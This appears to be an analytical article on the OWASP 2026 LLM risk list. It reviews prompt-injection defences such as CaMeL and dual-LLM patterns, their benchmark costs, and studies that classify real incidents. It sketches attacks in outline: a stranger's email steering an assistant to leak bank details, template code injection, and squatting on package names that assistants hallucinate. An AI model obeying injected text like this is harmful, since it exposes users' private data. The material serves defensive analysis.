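Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 edition's main advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP is also moving from advice towards enforcement. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which is meant to extend its guidance to controls that operate while an agent runs.

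Two papers from 2025 are the usual starting point for such designs, and David C recommends both. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a system called CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, then described six general patterns. The guiding principle of these patterns is that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

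| Pattern | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot summarise mail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any outside text | Outside text can still affect the content of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The task must split into small, independent parts |
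| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text; another processes the text but has no tools | The second model's answer may still be false or harmful |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | As with a fixed plan, outside text can affect content |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It addresses attacks in the user's own prompt |

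Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply three of these patterns to an email and calendar assistant: the fixed plan, the program and the dual LLM. CaMeL is an example of the program pattern. If Maria asked her assistant to answer the stranger's question about viewing times, the model might write this:

```
message = mail.read(selected)
times = calendar.free(this_week)
reply = LLM("answer the question", message, times)
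mail.send(reply, to=message.sender)
```

The model writes the program from Maria's request alone. A separate model call, without tools, then processes the stranger's message and drafts the reply. The program has no step that searches the mailbox, so the instruction to find the bank details doesn't change the sequence of actions. The stranger could still influence the wording of the reply, and private calendar data could end up in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this kind of assistant to lose little usefulness, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on the content of incoming messages.

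Their assessment is qualitative, but later papers have measured how much defences reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *AgentSys* (2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with malicious instructions in some of the data, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the agent completed about 64% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and about 31% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL and another isolating design, IsolateGPT, reduced successful attacks to zero, but each cut the share of completed tasks by more than half, which the paper attributes to their rigid execution paths. Its own system, which manages the agent's memory explicitly, completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent and also had high security. This suggests that a defence doesn't have to reduce task completion, although the result comes from the system's own developers. GPT-4o-mini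 is also an old model by now, and having to plan everything in advance might reduce a stronger model's task completion less.

*INFUSE* (2026) found less benefit from controls outside the model. It tested agents that work through a system shell, adding a gate that allowed or blocked commands according to a policy derived only from the user's request. The gate used CaMeL's core principle but did not reproduce the full system. Neither the gate nor an adaptation of Progent, another privilege control, clearly reduced successful attacks. The Progent adaptation also reduced task completion by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Only Meta-SecAlign, a defence in the model itself, measurably improved security.

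The paper's conclusion covers only these adaptations, so it does not contradict the result for CaMeL in *AgentSys*. Least privilege is also hard to apply to a shell, because that one tool can do almost anything, and OWASP recommends avoiding such open-ended tools where possible. But the finding is evidence against relying on outer controls alone, so a model that resists more attacks is still worth having, even if no model resists them all.

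*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defences. Of these, 33 require extra computation, and most cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way. For example, Maria might ask her assistant to do whatever the building inspector's latest email requires. The assistant would then have to follow instructions in the email, so a design that stops incoming text from choosing actions would also stop it from doing what she asked.

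## What happens when real incidents are sorted into the categories

Two studies from 2026 sorted records of real flaws and incidents into the entries of the LLM list. In the first, people labelled 100 security advisories for open-source software. In the second, two leaders of the list had language models label thousands of incidents and compared the results with a vote by security practitioners.

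### Security advisories for open-source software

When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source package on GitHub, the maintainers can publish an advisory that lists the affected versions, the severity and the CWE number of the weakness. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's database for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that contained words such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain", and found 295. An advisory can mention a language model even though the package has little to do with one, so they reviewed all 133 affected packages by hand and excluded 35 advisories. They drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260.

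Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory one or more entries from the 2025 edition. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of code-level weakness. Code injection was the most common CWE among the 295 advisories, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds an object from untrusted data, had 22 each. Web developers have dealt with all three for years. However, the choice of data made any other result unlikely, because maintainers pick CWE numbers from an existing catalogue and publish advisories about code they can repair. The finding is good evidence about the software around language models, but little evidence about weaknesses in how the models themselves behave.

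One of the advisories concerns spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. Programs like this often build prompts with a template engine, which fills in the blanks in a template. Some engines also evaluate expressions in the template, so an attacker who can insert text there can run code on the server. The advisory is labeled CWE-94, code injection, which identifies the flaw to repair but not that the attacker's text may arrive through a prompt template or model output. Shifat and colleagues use the LLM list to describe that route. They cite the advisory under Supply Chain because a flaw in one package becomes exploitable in the applications that build on it.

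Supply Chain was the most common entry, applying to 44 of the 100 advisories. Excessive Agency applied to 20, Prompt Injection to 18, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Unbounded Consumption to 17 each, and Improper Output Handling to 12. Data and Model Poisoning applied to seven and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses to one. System Prompt Leakage and Misinformation applied to none.

Supply Chain ranks first partly because the researchers used GitHub's database, where every advisory concerns a package that other developers install. The entry could apply to nearly all of them. The 44 advisories assigned to it involved 37 different CWEs, so the label indicates where the faulty code came from but little about what is wrong with it.

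Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. Of the 18 labeled Prompt Injection, ten also had Improper Output Handling, ten also had Excessive Agency, and seven had all three labels. In one of those seven, an attacker's prompt influenced the arguments that a model passed to a tool, the application failed to check them, and the tool forwarded them for execution. The three entries describe successive stages of this attack, so a developer can use them to find three places to stop it. But anyone counting incidents by category has to decide whether to count it once or three times.

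### Comparing incidents with the vote

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 reports from three databases of software vulnerabilities and from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI, and counted each incident once. Of these reports, 6,639 had enough detail to label, including 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each report and chose one of the 20 candidate entries for the 2026 edition, or marked the report as out of scope.

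About 29 practitioners voted by scoring the importance of each candidate. Lambros and Wilson put the votes and the estimated incident rates on a common scale, then weighted the votes at 75% and the incident rates at 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave the votes more weight because a single noisy year of incidents could otherwise override the practitioners' judgement. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many incidents the models had missed for Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption, so they placed these three by the vote alone. In their analysis, the rise of Unbounded Consumption from tenth to sixth place therefore has no support from incidents.

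The rankings from the vote and the incidents agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20. The 90% interval ran from -0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slightly worse than chance to moderate. Five candidates differed most between the two rankings. Their ranks below are out of 20, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Candidate | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
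| Prompt Injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation (attacks through a common standard for connecting models to tools) | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The practitioners' scores and the incident counts should differ somewhat, because the scores rate importance and the counts measure frequency. Lambros and Wilson think memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are too new to have left many public records. That is plausible, but records would also be scarce if practitioners had overrated these threats, and only later incidents can show which explanation is right.

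Sensitive Information Disclosure was near the top of both rankings. In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros advises companies to spend first where the vote and the incidents agree, and to adjust for their own exposure. This is reasonable advice, but Sensitive Information Disclosure is one of the categories into which the labelling put too many incidents.

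OWASP credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributing to the 2026 edition. The survey had 29 respondents, but others could have contributed by writing or reviewing. Invicti defends the weighting by arguing that one year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but far fewer voted.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Lambros and Wilson didn't use the raw counts, because the models made mistakes. Precision is the share of incidents labelled with an entry that really belong to it. Recall is the share of incidents belonging to the entry that the models found. Their statistical model is more elaborate, but its correction is roughly:

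true count ≈ labelled count × precision ÷ recall

If the models labeled 80 incidents as Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, only about 10 would belong there, because precision for this entry was 13%. If recall were 50%, the models would have found half of the real cases, so the true count would be about 21.

Low precision thus reduces the estimate and low recall increases it. The paper explains this inconsistently. It first states that entries with low precision get large upward corrections because much of their count is noise, but noise calls for a downward correction. It later describes a downward correction for entries with precision above 50%, and nothing in the formula would reverse the direction below that. An upward correction makes sense only if recall is low enough to outweigh the effect of precision. The mistake may be only in the explanation, but it concerns the step that turns labels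 into ranks.

The assumptions about recall can matter a great deal. For 16 of the 20 candidates, Lambros and Wilson had no measurement of recall in the AIAAIC reports and assumed a value of around 1%. They hadn't measured precision in those reports either, and assumed 50% on average. With these averages, the formula estimates 500 incidents from ten labelled reports. The 342 AIAAIC reports could therefore influence the estimates much more than their number suggests.

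The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of incidents that belong to no entry. In one passage, the models' agreed label for 2,394 of the 6,639 incidents is "out of scope". In another, the classifier never uses that label and assigns an entry even to the roughly 38% of human-checked incidents that fit none. These passages can't describe the same classifier. They may refer to two different systems, since the published data keeps the three models' votes apart from another set of labels. On both accounts, more than a third of the material lies outside the LLM list. Most of it must be ordinary software flaws whose reports mention AI, because AIAAIC supplied only 342 reports.

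### Whether the categories are distinct

Precision was 93% for Prompt Injection and Supply Chain, but 31% for Hidden Context Exposure and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Low precision can mean that the models label poorly or that the categories overlap, and the paper has examples of both. The models confused vector weaknesses with data poisoning, although Lambros and Wilson consider the two distinct. Hidden Context Exposure overlaps with Prompt Injection, because attackers often extract an application's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection. Such an incident belongs in both categories, so if a labeller may choose only one, either choice could be marked wrong.

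The single human reviewer also had trouble sorting the incidents. The reviewer checked 1,200 of them, first without seeing the models' votes, and these first labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overruled the consensus in 553 cases. Lambros and Wilson call the reliance on one reviewer their central limitation, because nobody knows whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

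The two labellers in Shifat and colleagues' study did agree, which suggests that people can apply the entries consistently if they have written guidelines and can choose more than one. Their task was also easier, because they had ten entries instead of 20 and read only software advisories. Lambros and Wilson also tested their method on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled. It reproduced 26% of the labels, which is weak support at best.

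### What "robust" means

Lambros and Wilson describe the expert ranking as robust despite its weak agreement with the incidents. To test this, they had four language models relabel the human-checked incidents. None was more accurate than the existing classifier, and none produced an incident ranking reliably closer to the reviewer's.

The test shows that the incident ranking is stable when the classifier changes. It can't show that the experts were right, because their votes don't depend on a classifier. It is also not a demanding test of stability, because three of the four models had taken part in the original labelling and the fourth, Mistral Large, dates from 2024. One reviewer again produced the standard of comparison and also did the statistical review. The authors call the study exploratory and want independent people to repeat both jobs. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security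 problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, adds that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

The blended ranking is less precise than a numbered list suggests. Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure are almost certain to be in the top three, but which comes first depends on the blending method. Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning overlap in the middle. Lambros and Wilson could not separate the last four entries, though the published list numbers them. Misinformation is one of these four, and the analysis doesn't support a particular rank for it within the group, although commentators have attributed its rise from ninth to seventh place to the incident data.

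### Why prompt injection is rare in the incident record

The 2026 edition attributes the low count to good defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Invicti goes further and takes the count as a sign that the defences are working.

The incidents can't establish that defences explain why prompt injection, the leading risk, ranks only twelfth. The collection contains reported incidents and no record of failed attacks, so the low count could equally come from poor reporting or from a smaller risk than experts believe. Flaws can also remain common in the databases when good defences exist. SQL injection was still second on MITRE's 2025 list despite its excellent remedy, and prompt injection has no comparable one. Partial defences may well prevent many attacks, but they probably don't explain the low ranking on their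 own.

Lambros's explanation differs from that of the list he co-leads. He told RockCyber's readers that prompt injection doesn't suit CVE records, because the model is working as designed, but on text that shouldn't have been trusted. Often there is no faulty version, no patch, and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken.

This explanation fits the way the databases work. If Maria's email assistant sends her tenants' bank details to a stranger, no package necessarily contains a flaw that its maintainers could fix, so there may be no advisory to publish. If the stranger's text reaches a system shell through a carelessly written tool, the tool has an ordinary command injection flaw and somebody can file an advisory. The databases would therefore record prompt injection mainly when it exploits a conventional weakness. Neither study tested this explanation, but it accounts for the low count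 without assuming that the defences are strong.

It may also help explain why prompt injection is common in Shifat and colleagues' sample, where it ranked third, and rare in Lambros and Wilson's. Another likely reason is that Shifat and colleagues could give an advisory more than one label. By their figures, 13 of their 18 prompt injection advisories were also labelled Improper Output Handling or Excessive Agency. If they had been limited to one label, they might have filed many of these 13 under the flaw that did the damage, and at most five of the 18 would certainly have stayed under Prompt Injection.

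The two studies also used different material. Shifat and colleagues removed packages unrelated to language models, while Lambros and Wilson's keyword search brought in many reports about other kinds of AI. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 90% interval for prompt injection's incident rank runs from 4 to 18. Relabelling one set of incidents twice, once with a single label per incident and once with several, would show how much of the difference comes from the labelling method.

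### Whether misinformation is a security risk

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. It ranked second by incidents in Lambros and Wilson's study but was absent from Shifat and colleagues' sample. This is unsurprising because maintainers don't publish an advisory when a model gives a wrong answer. A database of AI controversies does record wrong answers, among many other things.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rank largely to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the AIAAIC reports. A deepfake video about a politician could go under Misinformation because it misleads, under Weaponized LLM Abuse because somebody made it to do harm, or under a third candidate, Cross-Modal Safety Bypass, because it uses images and sound. They accept that even people can't reliably tell the three apart. But their explanation doesn't account for all the numbers. They report 863 incidents of Weaponized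 LLM Abuse and attribute this to a definition broad enough to include deepfakes. If that is the number of labelled incidents, at least 521 must have come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which are unlikely to contain deepfakes, so many may be mislabelled.

The published list interprets the same data differently. In a passage Invicti quotes, it warns that when a model's confident output drives a decision or a tool call, a wrong answer becomes a wrong action, and that "the record says that failure lands more often than the vote assumes". A deepfake is a poor example of that failure because the model produced what its user wanted, and the people it deceived may never have used the application. If deepfakes make up much of the count, the incidents are weak evidence about wrong answers inside applications, however serious that risk may be.

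A security list could reasonably leave out misinformation, since a false answer can occur without an attacker or a flaw in the application. Lambros and Wilson suspect that the practitioners ranked it low partly because there may be no flaw.

The case for including it is that the damage can be the same with or without an attacker. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. An assistant with write access to a live system could do much worse. Attackers can also exploit accidental errors. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, someone can publish malicious code under that name.

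The entry is most useful for cases like these, where an application or its user acts on the false output. Developers can make the application check a claim before acting on it. They can also limit what a wrong answer can change, which is also the remedy for excessive agency. A wrong answer that a reader only finds unhelpful is a quality problem. Deepfakes are a misuse of AI that the developer of an unrelated application can do nothing about, and counting them under the same entry makes the risk to that application look better documented than it is.
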